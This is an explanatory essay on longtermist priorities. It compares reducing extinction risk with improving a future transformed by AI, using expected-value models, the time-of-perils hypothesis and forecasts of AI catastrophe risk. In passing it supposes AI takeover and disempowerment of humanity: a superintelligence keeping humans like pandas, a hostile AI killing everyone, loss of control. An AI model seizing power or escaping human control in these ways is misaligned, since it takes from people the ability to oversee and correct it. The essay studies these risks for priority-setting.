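# Small risks of extinction and the shape of a transformed future: how to weigh them when setting priorities

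## The choice between preventing extinction and steering a changed world

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are a main consideration, or the main one, in today's most important choices. Longtermists disagree about what to work on. Some put preventing human extinction first, even if the chance of it is small. Others expect technology, especially AI, to change the world deeply within this century, and they think the values and institutions of that changed world matter more than a small chance of extinction. Much of this debate takes place in effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good with limited money and time.

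The disagreement became public in May 2026 on the movement's online forum. In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (2026) described a shift that puzzled her. A decade earlier, longtermists very often worked on events that would kill everyone. Now many worked on dangers they did not expect to kill everyone, such as a few people using AI to gain extreme power. She could see why a longtermist would care about extinction, since it is permanent and most other effects of our actions fade, but she found much less writing on why anyone should change priorities.

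Hutchinson found some possible reasons for the shift. AI systems have turned out to understand human intentions better than many people feared, which makes them less likely to pursue wholly alien goals. The American government also seemed less willing than she might have expected to restrain AI companies. But she listed other causes that could explain the shift without justifying it, such as the public finding concentrated power a more believable worry than extinction. She was inclined to rank the non-extinction dangers somewhat higher than before, but was nervous that she was following the general mood. Tobias Häberli, commenting on her post, partly disagreed about the trend. He agreed about the past two years but remembered more talk of positive visions a decade ago than in the years just before the shift.

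The philosopher William MacAskill replied the next day that he saw a less than 1% chance of an event by 2100 that prevents Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars. His estimate was this low because he expects some civilisation, perhaps one run by AI, to carry on after almost any disaster. He thought an event by 2100 that meaningfully affects the long-term value of that civilisation was more than 50% likely. That figure would be lower if the effect also had to be predictable, he added, but still higher than the first. MacAskill thought the shift was partly a correction, since work on AI safety (keeping AI systems under control and in line with human aims) still received perhaps ten to a hundred times the resources of work on AI-enabled concentration of human power. He also reported a survey from a February 2026 meeting, in which respondents ranked concentration of human power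 first among nine problems, power-seeking AI second and biological risks fifth. Sixteen people answered, and MacAskill warned that they had probably selected themselves.

Before this exchange, Tremlett (2025), in *Announcing*, had invited the forum's users to spend a week debating whether, at the margin, it is better to reduce the chance of our extinction than to increase the value of futures where we survive. That August, MacAskill (2025), in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, had introduced a series of essays on the second option, arguing that humanity, if it survives, will probably achieve only a small fraction of what it could.

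MacAskill's two figures are probabilities of events of different sizes, so they can't settle the choice by themselves. The first event would destroy nearly all of the future's value. The second would change that value by a "meaningful" amount, which could be a gain or a loss, and could be a few per cent or most of the total. If the probabilities are exactly 1% and 50%, the two events have equal stakes on average when the second changes the future's value by about 2%. The figures also leave out how much anyone can do about either event. Setting priorities therefore means comparing a small reduction in the chance of losing nearly everything with a modest improvement in a future that will probably arrive anyway.

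### The terms of the comparison

Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a dam above a town has a one in a thousand chance of bursting in any year, and a burst would kill 5,000 people. The expected loss is five lives a year, the same as at a road junction where five people die every year. A burst is a tail risk, meaning an unlikely outcome that would do very great harm. A council that looked only at its records of past deaths would repair the junction and leave the dam alone. The two may still not be equally urgent, because maximising expected value is only one of several rules for choosing under uncertainty.

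In the thread under Hutchinson's post, MacAskill wrote that if AI disempowers humanity, the chance that the human species continues past 2100 is above 50% and perhaps 80% or more. At 80%, humans die out by 2100 in a fifth of the cases where AI disempowers humanity. If the chance of disempowerment were 10% (a number chosen only for the arithmetic), the chance of extinction by that route would be 2%. The one-fifth and 2% figures are consistent, because the first is a conditional probability, which assumes that AI disempowers humanity, and the second also accounts for the chance that it does.

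Existential catastrophe includes extinction and any other event that permanently destroys most of the future's potential value. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) explains why the simplest definition, the end of the human species, fails. Every species ends eventually, if only with the heat death of the universe, so extinction is catastrophic only if it comes early. And if other intelligent, sentient beings replaced *Homo sapiens* and lived well, the impartial loss might be nil. Greaves therefore narrows the extinction version to the premature end of all Earth-originating intelligent, sentient life, then argues that this still leaves out events that would be similarly bad. A nuclear war might permanently reduce the survivors to subsistence, or a totalitarian regime might use advanced technology to control the whole world permanently. Greaves develops a broader definition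 based on the loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, where "large" might mean 90%, or reasonably 50%.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, gives an example of a catastrophe without extinction, in which a superintelligent AI takes over, creates a future of almost no value, and keeps some humans alive the way we keep giant pandas.

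Part of the apparent gap between Hutchinson and MacAskill in the May exchange exists because they were discussing different outcomes. Hutchinson wrote about the death of all humans, while MacAskill's figure of below 1% is for the end of everything that might ever come from Earth. If an AI killed every human and then settled the galaxy, that would count as extinction for Hutchinson but not toward MacAskill's figure.

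Some losses are too mild to count as existential catastrophes and still very large. *Beyond Existential Risk* illustrates this with a choice about world government. Terrorists could soon build a weapon that kills everyone, and the risk of extinction this century is 1%. A strong world government would cut that risk to zero, but it would also fix in place a more authoritarian order that lowers the value of civilisation by 5% at all future times. To compare the two, the essay splits the effect of an action into two parts:

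gain = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if we do avoid it. The subscript 0 means without the action, and 1 means with it. The first term is the action's existential impact, and the second is its trajectory impact. With K₀ set at 100, the world government gains 1 point through safety (0.01 × 100) and loses 5 through the worse order (1 × −5), a net loss of 4. If the risk of extinction were above 5%, the same government would be worth having. The 1% and the 5% are stipulated, so the example shows that the safest option can be the worse one, but not how often real choices are like this.

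The line between an ordinary world and a transformed one is harder to draw. An ordinary world continues present trends. In a transformed world, AI or another technology has changed society more deeply than the industrial revolution did. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser explains that the grantmaker now named Coefficient Giving used a similar test, which required a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. This is a high standard, because in his charts of six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history, the change after the industrial revolution is much larger than the changes around the Black Death or the two world wars. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, by contrast, class even electricity and the internet as "normal" in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment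 Institute.

The choice also depends partly on how fast AI changes the world. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes a view common among people who work on AI safety, that superintelligent systems will arrive within years and perhaps compress a century of technological progress into a decade. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI is transformative but expect the speed of the transformation to depend on how quickly people and organisations change. For example, a patient in 2040 would still live in a recognisable world if AI found new drugs faster while clinical trials still took years, but probably not if a century of medical progress arrived in ten years.

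Some writers call ordinary futures "normal" and transformed ones "weird", which can mislead. *Focusing on flourishing even when survival is unlikely* uses "weird" for any future very unlike what one would have predicted, such as one where a collapse destroys most human knowledge, even if no technology has transformed the world.

*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) sets out a strong form of longtermism. One of its conditions is that every option that is near-best overall does much more good in the far future than in the near future. The paper uses malaria bednets as a rough upper limit on how much near-term good a society can buy with its money. A strong longtermist with money to spend would therefore look for a project whose expected far-future benefits are many times greater than that limit, even though the nets would save children now. This condition does not favour preventing extinction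 over improving a future in which we survive, because both aim at uncertain benefits in the far future.

### Three things people call a small probability

People on both sides say that they are, or are not, willing to act on small probabilities. The phrase covers at least three situations.

Asteroids more than ten kilometres wide hit the Earth about once in 150 million years, so the chance of an impact in a given century is below one in a million. The geological record supports this estimate, which doesn't depend on a theory of history. A government could remove most of this risk by building a working system to deflect asteroids. The natural objection is that such an impact is too unlikely to justify the expense when the money could go towards preventing more likely harms.

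That objection has little force in the case of nuclear war. As Greaves recalls, President Kennedy put the chance of all-out war during the Cuban missile crisis "somewhere between one out of three and even". The difference that one person can make, however, is small. Someone who joins the diplomatic service to prevent a nuclear war might lower its probability by one in a million over a career. A critic can reasonably say that this person's effort is negligible, or that no one could tell whether it had worked. But that figure measures only one person's influence, and a government or a group of ten thousand diplomats would have much more influence over the same risk.

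The remaining case is a small credence, or degree of belief, that an argument is right. Suppose someone reads an argument that the first AI systems to run a government will fix its values for a billion years, and gives it one chance in a thousand of being sound. That figure isn't based on any record of past events, and pooling effort doesn't raise it. Another reader might just as honestly say one in ten or one in a million. Critics object that such numbers are unstable, and that anyone who can tell a story with large enough stakes can make a tiny credence look decisive. Unlike the asteroid figure, such a credence can change a lot when someone finds better evidence or a flaw in the reasoning.

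A single decision can involve more than one of these. If the diplomat's career lowers the chance of nuclear war by one in a million, and the diplomat has a 1% credence that such a war would end civilisation for good, the career lowers the chance of that outcome by one in a hundred million. Someone could reject the 1% and still accept the one in a million.

MacAskill's figure above 50% is the probability that some event matters. One person's chance of changing how that event turns out may still be as small as the diplomat's, so the figure doesn't make steering the future a safe bet.

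### The comparison as a chain of factors

For either kind of work, the expected gain from an effort is roughly a product:

expected gain = probability of the scenario × change one can make in it × value at stake × persistence of the effect

The last three factors together are the effort's leverage, which is how much good it does if that scenario turns out to be real. Persistence is the share of the effect that lasts. The table shows the chain for two imaginary projects, one against a pandemic that could kill everyone and one for better institutions in a world transformed by AI. All the numbers are invented, and the value of the whole future is set at 1.

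| Factor | Preventing extinction | Steering a transformed world |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the scenario | 1% (such a pandemic begins) | 50% (AI transforms the world) |
| Change one can make in it | 1 in 10,000 lower chance of extinction | 1 in 10,000 higher chance of the better institutions |
| Value at stake | 1 (the future that survival makes possible) | 0.05 (the gap between better and worse institutions) |
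| Persistence | 1/2 | 1/5 |
| Expected gain | 5 in 10 million | 5 in 10 million |

The numbers were chosen to make the two projects equal. Halving any entry in one column would make the other project better. A fiftyfold advantage in the first row, which is roughly what MacAskill's figures suggest, would be offset if the value at stake were twenty times smaller and the effect somewhat less durable.

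Real entries would be harder to fill in, and they would not be independent. The value at stake in the first column is the expected value of the future given that someone has prevented the catastrophe, which may differ from the value we would have predicted beforehand. Persistence matters in both columns. Better institutions can decay, and Hutchinson grants that if humans died out a few decades after a rescue, the later extinction would cancel the benefit. A technology that makes institutions permanent raises the last entry in the right column, and it may also raise the last entry in the left column if it lets people settle other planets. Entries in the second row can be negative, because an attempt to steer the future may make it worse, and so may a safety measure, as in the case of the world government.

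Writing the comparison this way helps show where people disagree. Someone who expects AI to spread slowly through society is disputing the first factor on the right. Someone who thinks most surviving civilisations would end up about equally good is disputing the third. Two people could also agree on every entry but disagree about what to do with the product. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, asks how much one should give up for a tiny probability of an astronomically large gain. Fanaticism is the thesis that any finite sacrifice is worth making for such a probability if the gain is large enough. A person who rejects it can accept all the arithmetic and still decline to act on it.

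## What a small reduction in extinction risk is worth

The case for putting extinction first often begins with a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Pierson and Gibert quote at the start of *#18 David Thorstad*, an episode of their bioethics podcast. Parfit asked people to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed most people see the step from peace to the war that kills 99% as the biggest. Parfit thought the step from 99% to 100% was very much bigger, because if everyone dies, all the people who might have lived later are lost as well.

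In 2013 the philosopher Nick Bostrom put numbers on this idea. Thorstad (2023) reconstructs and criticises his argument in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. If humanity never leaves Earth, keeps a population of one billion, and lasts another billion years, there will be 10¹⁸ more years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Lowering the chance of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, then has an expected gain of 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸, or a hundred million lives. Bostrom called these assumptions conservative because they leave out space settlement and minds that run on computers. With both included, he put the possible number of future lives at 10⁵².

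The argument assumes that future lives count as much as present ones and that adding happy people to the world is good. Many people reject the second assumption. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University and the best-known critic of these calculations, grants both assumptions to dispute only the arithmetic.

### Four lives per dollar

Bostrom's 10⁻⁸ has no cost attached, so a donor can't use it alone to decide what to fund. In his 2026 work on small probabilities, Tarsney takes a cost from Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who estimated in 2017 that spending $250 billion on biosecurity would remove at least 1% of the risk that the misuse of biotechnology causes human extinction within a century. He uses 1% for the total risk of extinction, the median answer from a group of forecasters with good records on short-term questions, and assumes that biotechnology accounts for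 a tenth of it. He also assumes that the future will contain ten billion lives per century for a billion years, or 10¹⁷ lives.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Risk of extinction over the next century | 1%, or 10⁻² |
| Part of it due to biotechnology (one tenth) | 10⁻³ |
| Reduction from the spending (1% of that part) | 10⁻⁵ |
| Reduction per dollar (divide by 2.5 × 10¹¹) | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Expected lives per dollar (multiply by 10¹⁷) | 4 |

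GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimated in January 2025 that the best programme on its list, vitamin A supplements for children, saves a life for about $3,500. At Tarsney's rate, spending the same $3,500 on biosecurity would save 14,000 lives in expectation.

Some of these inputs are uncertain. Tarsney assumes that every dollar of the $250 billion buys the same reduction in risk, and he says that published estimates of how much risk money can remove are scarce and largely guesswork. But biosecurity would still match vitamin A if the future held 7 trillion lives instead of 10¹⁷, so an objection has to shrink the result by a factor of about 14,000 before it changes what a donor should do.

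### If the danger never passes

The figure of 10¹⁷ lives is based on the assumption that if humanity survives this century, it will last another ten million centuries, or a billion years. Even a very small continuing risk makes that unlikely. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* gives an example before arguing against Thorstad. If the chance of extinction is only 0.001% in each thousand years, the chance of lasting a billion years is about 0.0045%.

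Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, works out what continuing risk does to the value of a rescue. He starts from a model by the philosopher Toby Ord in which every century of human life has the same value v, every century carries the same risk r of extinction, and nothing of value follows extinction. The chance of getting through the present century is 1 − r, the chance of getting through the next one as well is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is

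v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

The future is worth four times the value of a single century if the risk of extinction is 20% per century, and 999 times the value of a single century if the risk is 0.1%.

Now suppose someone removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later centuries as they were. The risk falls from r to (1 − f)r, so the chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Survival brings the value of this century plus the expected value of the later ones, which is v + v(1 − r)/r, or v/r. The gain from the action is the extra chance multiplied by what survival brings:

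gain = fr × v/r = fv

In this model, the value of cutting this century's extinction risk by a given fraction does not depend on the size of the risk, r. Halving a risk of 20% is worth half a century of human life, and so is halving a risk of 2%. When r is higher, halving it reduces the chance of extinction by more, but humanity can expect a shorter future if it survives, and the two effects offset each other exactly. Removing all of this century's risk is worth no more than one century of human life.

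By Tarsney's figures, the biosecurity programme removes 1% of a tenth of the total risk, so f in this formula is 0.001. A century holds ten billion lives, so the gain is ten million lives for $250 billion, or $25,000 per life, whatever the level of risk. That is 100,000 times worse than four lives per dollar, and about seven times worse than vitamin A supplements. The programme would still be good public policy, since many governments will pay tens of thousands of dollars for a year of healthy life, but a donor looking for the most good per dollar would choose the supplements.

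Thorstad uses some of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimates of biological risk but finds biosecurity less cost-effective than they do. Under one of their three models, biosecurity costs $18 to $50 per year of life saved. When Thorstad assumes a total risk of 20% per century and a programme that protects only the present century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. In that model, biological extinction is a tiny part of the total risk, so most of the people saved from a pandemic would soon face other dangers.

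Under the assumptions so far, the value of removing a given fraction of a permanent risk does not depend on how high the risk is. Under other assumptions, a higher risk makes reductions less valuable. If money buys a fixed number of percentage points, each point is worth 0.01 × v/r, so cutting a tenth of a percentage point from a 0.2% risk does a hundred times as much good as cutting it from a 20% risk. Rising prosperity also makes reductions worth more when the permanent risk is low. Suppose the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. Thorstad shows that a 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth 50 centuries at today's value if the risk is 0.2%, and half a century if it is 20%. Faster growth widens the gap because the most valuable centuries are the latest ones, which people facing a permanent 20% risk almost never reach.

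Lasting protection adds less value than one might expect. An institution that permanently cut the risk per century by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, would add only five-ninths of a century's value. This is a problem for people who argue that preventing extinction must come first because the danger is so great. Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert that he doubts the danger is great, but he aims his models at people who think it is.

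### The time of perils

Most people who think the risk is high don't expect it to stay high for ever. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" that a civilisation goes through after it learns to make world-altering technology and before it learns to control it. On this hypothesis, existential risk is high now and will fall very low if we survive the period.

Thorstad adds this to his model. The risk is r for N centuries, including this one, and then drops to a lower level s for all later centuries. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is then worth

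gain = fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − s)/s

The part before the plus sign is at most one century's value. The part after it is the added chance of surviving this century, times the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries, times the value of the safe future. The safe future is worth nearly 1,000 centuries if s is 0.1%, and nearly 10,000 if s is 0.01%. The table gives his results, in multiples of one century's value, for a 10% cut in this century's risk when r is 20%.

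| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

The length of the dangerous period matters because the chance of surviving it shrinks with every century it lasts. Thorstad compares a short period to a weekend with a 20% chance of death each day and a long, happy life likely afterwards. It makes sense to spend nearly everything on surviving the weekend. If the same daily danger lasted a year, you would almost certainly die whatever you did, so it would make more sense to enjoy the time you had left.

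With Tarsney's figures, and a dangerous period that ends with this century, the risk must fall from 1% to about 0.14% per century for biosecurity to match vitamin A. This sevenfold reduction doesn't seem outlandish. To recover the full four lives per dollar, the risk must fall to about one in ten million per century. A moderate version of the hypothesis is therefore enough to make work to reduce extinction risk competitive with the best global health charities, but that work is thousands of times better only under an extreme version.

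Thorstad examines three arguments for the hypothesis. One, suggested by Sagan and Ord, is that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power. Thorstad thinks this argument lacks detail, and the effect looks too small where he can test it. If the world's nations united under a single government that cared about everyone's survival, a government now responsible for 5% of the world's people would become responsible for twenty times as many. For China and India, which each have more than 15% of the world's people, the increase would be less than sevenfold. Thorstad thinks pessimists need a much larger change.

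Thorstad rates an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more highly. In Aschenbrenner's model, producing consumer goods raises existential risk and producing safety lowers it. As people grow richer, another unit of consumption adds less to their lives, and they have more to lose by dying. A society that allocates its resources well therefore moves workers and research into safety, and under a range of assumptions the risk first rises and then falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that the risks pessimists fear most, such as engineered pandemics and AI, come more from new technology than from consumption. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a system that deflects asteroids away from Earth could deflect them towards it. And real societies underspend on safety, because each country pays the full cost of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit.

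The third argument is that humanity will be safer once it lives on many planets, because an asteroid or a supervolcano is very unlikely to devastate two planets in quick succession. But Ord puts all natural risks at one in ten thousand per century, against one in six for total existential risk. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop an AI able to take over Earth. Settlements many light years apart might give real protection, but he expects them to take millennia, and we probably wouldn't survive a time of perils that long.

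Thorstad doesn't examine AI as a possible way out of the time of perils. In a footnote he says that the idea, in which a single AI-backed authority manages the remaining risks, raises too many questions for one paper. Under Harris's summary of the paper, one commenter complained that advanced AI is the main reason most people believe in the time of perils. Another replied that a paper should be about one thing, and that this one usefully showed how much depends on the hypothesis. Both commenters seem right. Thorstad has shown that pessimists need risk to fall steeply, but he hasn't tested whether AI would make it fall, as many of them would argue.

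The researcher Carl Shulman gave a fuller version of that reason in a comment on Thorstad's forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*. He wrote that cheap detection and sterilisation could make society immune to biological attack, and that local production could let industry regrow after a disruption. AI systems that share human aims could block hostile ones, and could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. Shulman put the chance of reaching some such stable state above 50%. These safeguards are speculative, with little evidence for any one of them. Most of them address different threats, so several would probably have to work before the total risk became very low.

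Nearly everything on Shulman's list is a feature of a transformed world. Without powerful AI or distant settlements, it is hard to see what would reduce the risk of extinction to one in ten million per century and keep it there. So people who prioritize preventing extinction because of astronomical stakes are usually counting on a transformation too.

### Where the rescued probability goes

In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad raises a different doubt, which he calls rapid diminution. Larger long-run effects are usually less likely than smaller ones, and an action's expected value depends on how quickly the probabilities fall. If each tenfold increase in size makes an effect a fifth as likely, larger effects add more to the expected value than smaller ones, and the total can become enormous. If it makes an effect a fiftieth as likely, larger effects add less and less. In Thorstad's example,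 the number of lives an action saves follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of ten. The chance of saving more than fifty lives is then below one in a million, and astronomical effects are so improbable that they add practically nothing.

The value of making extinction soon less likely depends on which futures become more likely instead. The usual calculation assumes that the freed probability spreads over all the other futures, including those that last a billion years, in proportion to how likely they already were. One participant rejected this assumption in a 2025 thread on the effective altruism forum, *Is there actually a standard or convincing response to David*, in which David Mathers asked whether anyone had properly answered Thorstad. The participant argued that the easiest way to avoid extinction in 2025 is to postpone it until 2026. Suppose a project lowers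 the chance that everyone dies this decade by one in a million, but nearly all of that probability goes to futures in which everyone dies twenty years later. At ten billion lives per century, the project gains the equivalent of about 2,000 lives and makes the billion-year futures hardly more likely.

Whether this picture is right depends on the danger. A surgeon who removes a burst appendix from a healthy 22-year-old woman gives her much more than an extra week, because she regains the life expectancy of other healthy women her age. The operation does much less for a patient who is also dying of heart failure. An asteroid is like the appendix, because once deflected, it doesn't make another disaster likely. Thorstad accepts that asteroid detection may be an exception to rapid diminution. From the 1990s onward, an American programme mapped about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids wider than one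 kilometre for $70 million, and he allows that its long-term benefits may have exceeded those of the best short-term use of that money.

One commenter in Mathers's thread, who was not defending longtermism itself, argued that *The Case for Strong Longtermism* had rebutted Thorstad's paper before he wrote it. The commenter reasoned that if asteroid monitoring beats the best global health charity, any donor has a longtermist option that is better than the short-term one. Others answered that longtermists mostly fund work on AI, where the evidence is far weaker. They also said that the asteroid programme may already have the money it needs, and that if AI is as dangerous as many longtermists believe, the future that asteroid monitoring protects is less likely to arrive. The commenter's reasoning holds for the narrow claim about asteroid monitoring, but it doesn't extend to a laboratory safety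 rule or an AI treaty, whose supporters need to explain why the danger wouldn't return a few years later.

Rapid diminution and permanent risk overlap. If a rescued population soon dies of something else, the constant-risk model already includes that loss, so applying a further discount for rapid diminution may count it twice.

### How many people there will be

The calculations so far are based on at least ten billion lives in every century that humanity survives, which demographers don't expect. Thorstad reports that the average number of children per woman worldwide has fallen from more than five in 1965 to about 2.3, and that a population shrinks in the long run if the figure stays below two. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if the average settles at 1.66, at most 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even with no risk of extinction. With 30 billion future lives in place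 of 10¹⁷, Tarsney's calculation gives a cost of about $830,000 per life. Wars and famines far short of extinction would also look more important by comparison, because they could prevent a noticeable share of all future births.

One reply is that groups with large families will make up a growing share of the population until the decline reverses. Thorstad answers that fertility is falling quickly even in those groups, that children only partly inherit their parents' attitudes to family size, and that the process would take centuries. He also doubts that technology will help, since birth rates fell while washing machines and disposable nappies made raising children easier. A participant in Mathers's thread replied that the present trend can't be stable over very long periods, and that many people want to create vast numbers of digital minds while no clear group opposes this. Thorstad's count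 excludes digital minds.

The demographic evidence is good for this century but weak for the distant future. The projection of 30 billion births holds only if one social pattern lasts for many centuries, despite any changes in technology, religion and the family. The scenario is reasonable, and more carefully grounded than the assumption that people will fill every place that could support them, but it is a poor upper limit on future births.

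Even if humanity settles space, a high risk of extinction in later centuries makes preventing extinction now less valuable. Thorstad reworks a model of Tarsney's in which humanity spreads in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. In that model, a million dollars spent on preventing extinction does more good than a million spent on global health if the later risk of extinction is below about 1.3% per century. If settlers instead spend a thousand years building up each new world before moving on to the next star, as Thorstad supposes, the risk has to be below about 0.15%. With that delay and a risk of 1.3%, spending on global health is 500 times better.

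### A small credence in a vast future

Each of these objections describes a way the future could be small, but expected value is an average, so a small chance of a vast future can account for most of it. Tarsney thinks it would be overconfident to give the time of perils hypothesis a probability below 0.1%. Suppose the probability is 0.1%, the future holds 10¹⁷ lives if the hypothesis is true, and the future is worth nothing if it is false. The expected number of future lives is then 10¹⁴, and the biosecurity programme saves a life for $250, which is still fourteen times as many lives per dollar as vitamin A.

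The credence could fall to about one in 14,000 before the two options had equal expected value. The effect is far stronger with Bostrom's largest figure, 10⁵² lives. Tarsney points out that even a one in a billion billion chance of that many lives adds 10³⁴ to the expected total. Whether anyone should rely on credences that small, or let them decide a choice, is a separate dispute.

Tarsney adds that uncertainty tends to raise the estimate when it spans orders of magnitude. Suppose your best guess is 10¹⁷ future lives, but you think 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ are equally likely. Their average is about 5 × 10¹⁷, five times the best guess. If the error could be a factor of a thousand in either direction, the average is 500 times the best guess. The average rises because the true number could be many times the best guess but can't be less than zero.

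Citing the economist Martin Weitzman, Shulman argued in his comment on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that using the average of several possible risk levels can understate the expected value of the future. Suppose the permanent risk is equally likely to be 10% or 0.01% per century. Survivors of this century would then have a future worth either 10 or 10,000 centuries, which averages to about 5,000. Calculating from the average risk, about 5%, gives only 20 centuries.

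However, as another commenter on the post noticed, the long future comes almost entirely from the world where the risk was always low, and there is little danger there to remove. In Thorstad's model, removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth fv in both the 10% world and the 0.01% world, so it is worth fv on average. Uncertainty about a constant risk therefore makes the future look more valuable, but it doesn't raise the value of reducing this century's risk. That value rises with our credence that this century is dangerous and the centuries after it will be safe.

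A donor can put this into Tarsney's calculation. Someone who thinks humanity has a 10% chance of lasting safety after this century and, if safe, a 10% chance of keeping a population of ten billion for a billion years expects at least 10¹⁵ future lives. With 10¹⁵ expected lives, the biosecurity programme saves a life for $25.

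## How likely extinction and transformation are

Tarsney took his 1% risk of extinction from a 2022 tournament, using the median forecast of the superforecasters, people with good records on short-term questions. Subject specialists in the same tournament gave 6%. If Tarsney had used their figure, the biosecurity programme would save 24 lives per dollar instead of four. Other estimates of the risk range from about 0.1% to 75%, and much of that variation exists because the forecasters were considering different events.

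### The older estimates

The best-known estimate is still Ord's, from his 2020 book *The Precipice*, which put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at one in six. That includes catastrophes other than extinction. Most of the risk comes from AI, which Ord put at one in ten, and engineered pandemics, which he put at one in thirty. He put nuclear war at one in a thousand.

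Participants in the 2022 tournament forecast extinction and catastrophe separately. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped to run it, explained in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that a "catastrophe" meant the death of at least 10% of the world's people within five years. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median specialist put catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and extinction at 6%, while the median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%. These figures imply that the groups also disagreed about the chance that a catastrophe would kill everyone, with specialists putting it at about three in ten and superforecasters at one in nine.

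The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction caused by AI alone was 0.38%. AI specialists gave 3%, and people who study existential risk in general gave 4.75%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports these figures along with a much larger survey of its own, conducted in October 2023, of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Among the 1,321 who received the main question, the median estimate was a 5% chance of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high answers.

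Other participants answered a narrower version of the question, in which the same outcome happens because humans fail to control AI. That is only one of the ways AI could cause the outcome, so it can't be more likely than the broader event. Yet 51% of those who answered the narrower version put the chance above 10%, compared with 47% for the broader one. The gap may be due to chance, since different people answered the two versions, but consistent answers would have produced a gap in the other direction.

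### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

The most detailed recent figures come from a panel of computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and members of the public, who answer new questions every month. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the panel and launched it publicly with *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. It gave separate estimates for a world of slow progress, where AI is only a capable assistant, and one of rapid progress, where by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the median expert's answers.

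| AI causes the death of over 10% of people | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

If progress is rapid, the median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause at 15% by 2100 and attributes two thirds of the risk to AI. If progress is slow, AI's share is about 30%. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and prompt governments to act.

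None of these is a forecast of extinction, but applying the tournament's ratios to the 10% figure gives a roughly 1% to 3% chance that AI kills everyone by 2100 in the rapid world. The true ratio could be higher for AI than for other dangers, because a virus may die out before it reaches the last isolated villages, whereas a hostile AI, as Hutchinson notes, might set out to kill everyone.

The overall risk also depends on how likely rapid progress is. Aigazine reports that the panel's experts gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance. If the risk in every other scenario were the same as under slow progress, the overall chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 would be just under 4%. It would be higher if progress in some of those scenarios fell between slow and rapid.

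Some people who build AI give higher figures. In September 2026 a senior researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). That same week Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, warned of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Such a loss of control is different from extinction because it could leave most people alive, although *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) presents Christiano's statement as support for the extinction warning.

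The 75% chance of catastrophe assumes that companies develop AI at full speed, taking 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms the top human experts. The figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses it to model how fast AI development should go. In the same example, the chance falls to 40% if companies must first make an evidence-based case that their systems are safe. Someone who thinks companies are unlikely to move at full speed can accept both numbers and still put the overall risk far lower.

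Estimates also depend a lot on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) polled people attending an event at Harvard on nearly the same question that Grace's researchers answered, and their median answer before the event was around 50%. The attendees had chosen to come, and AI had advanced considerably since 2023, so the tenfold difference is little evidence of which group is right. Kauk (2026) gave the researchers' question to 241 language models in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. The models' median was 10%, and the middle 90% of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the middle 90% of the human researchers ranged from 0% to 70%. The models' agreement adds almost no evidence, since they probably learned the number from human writing, including published polls.

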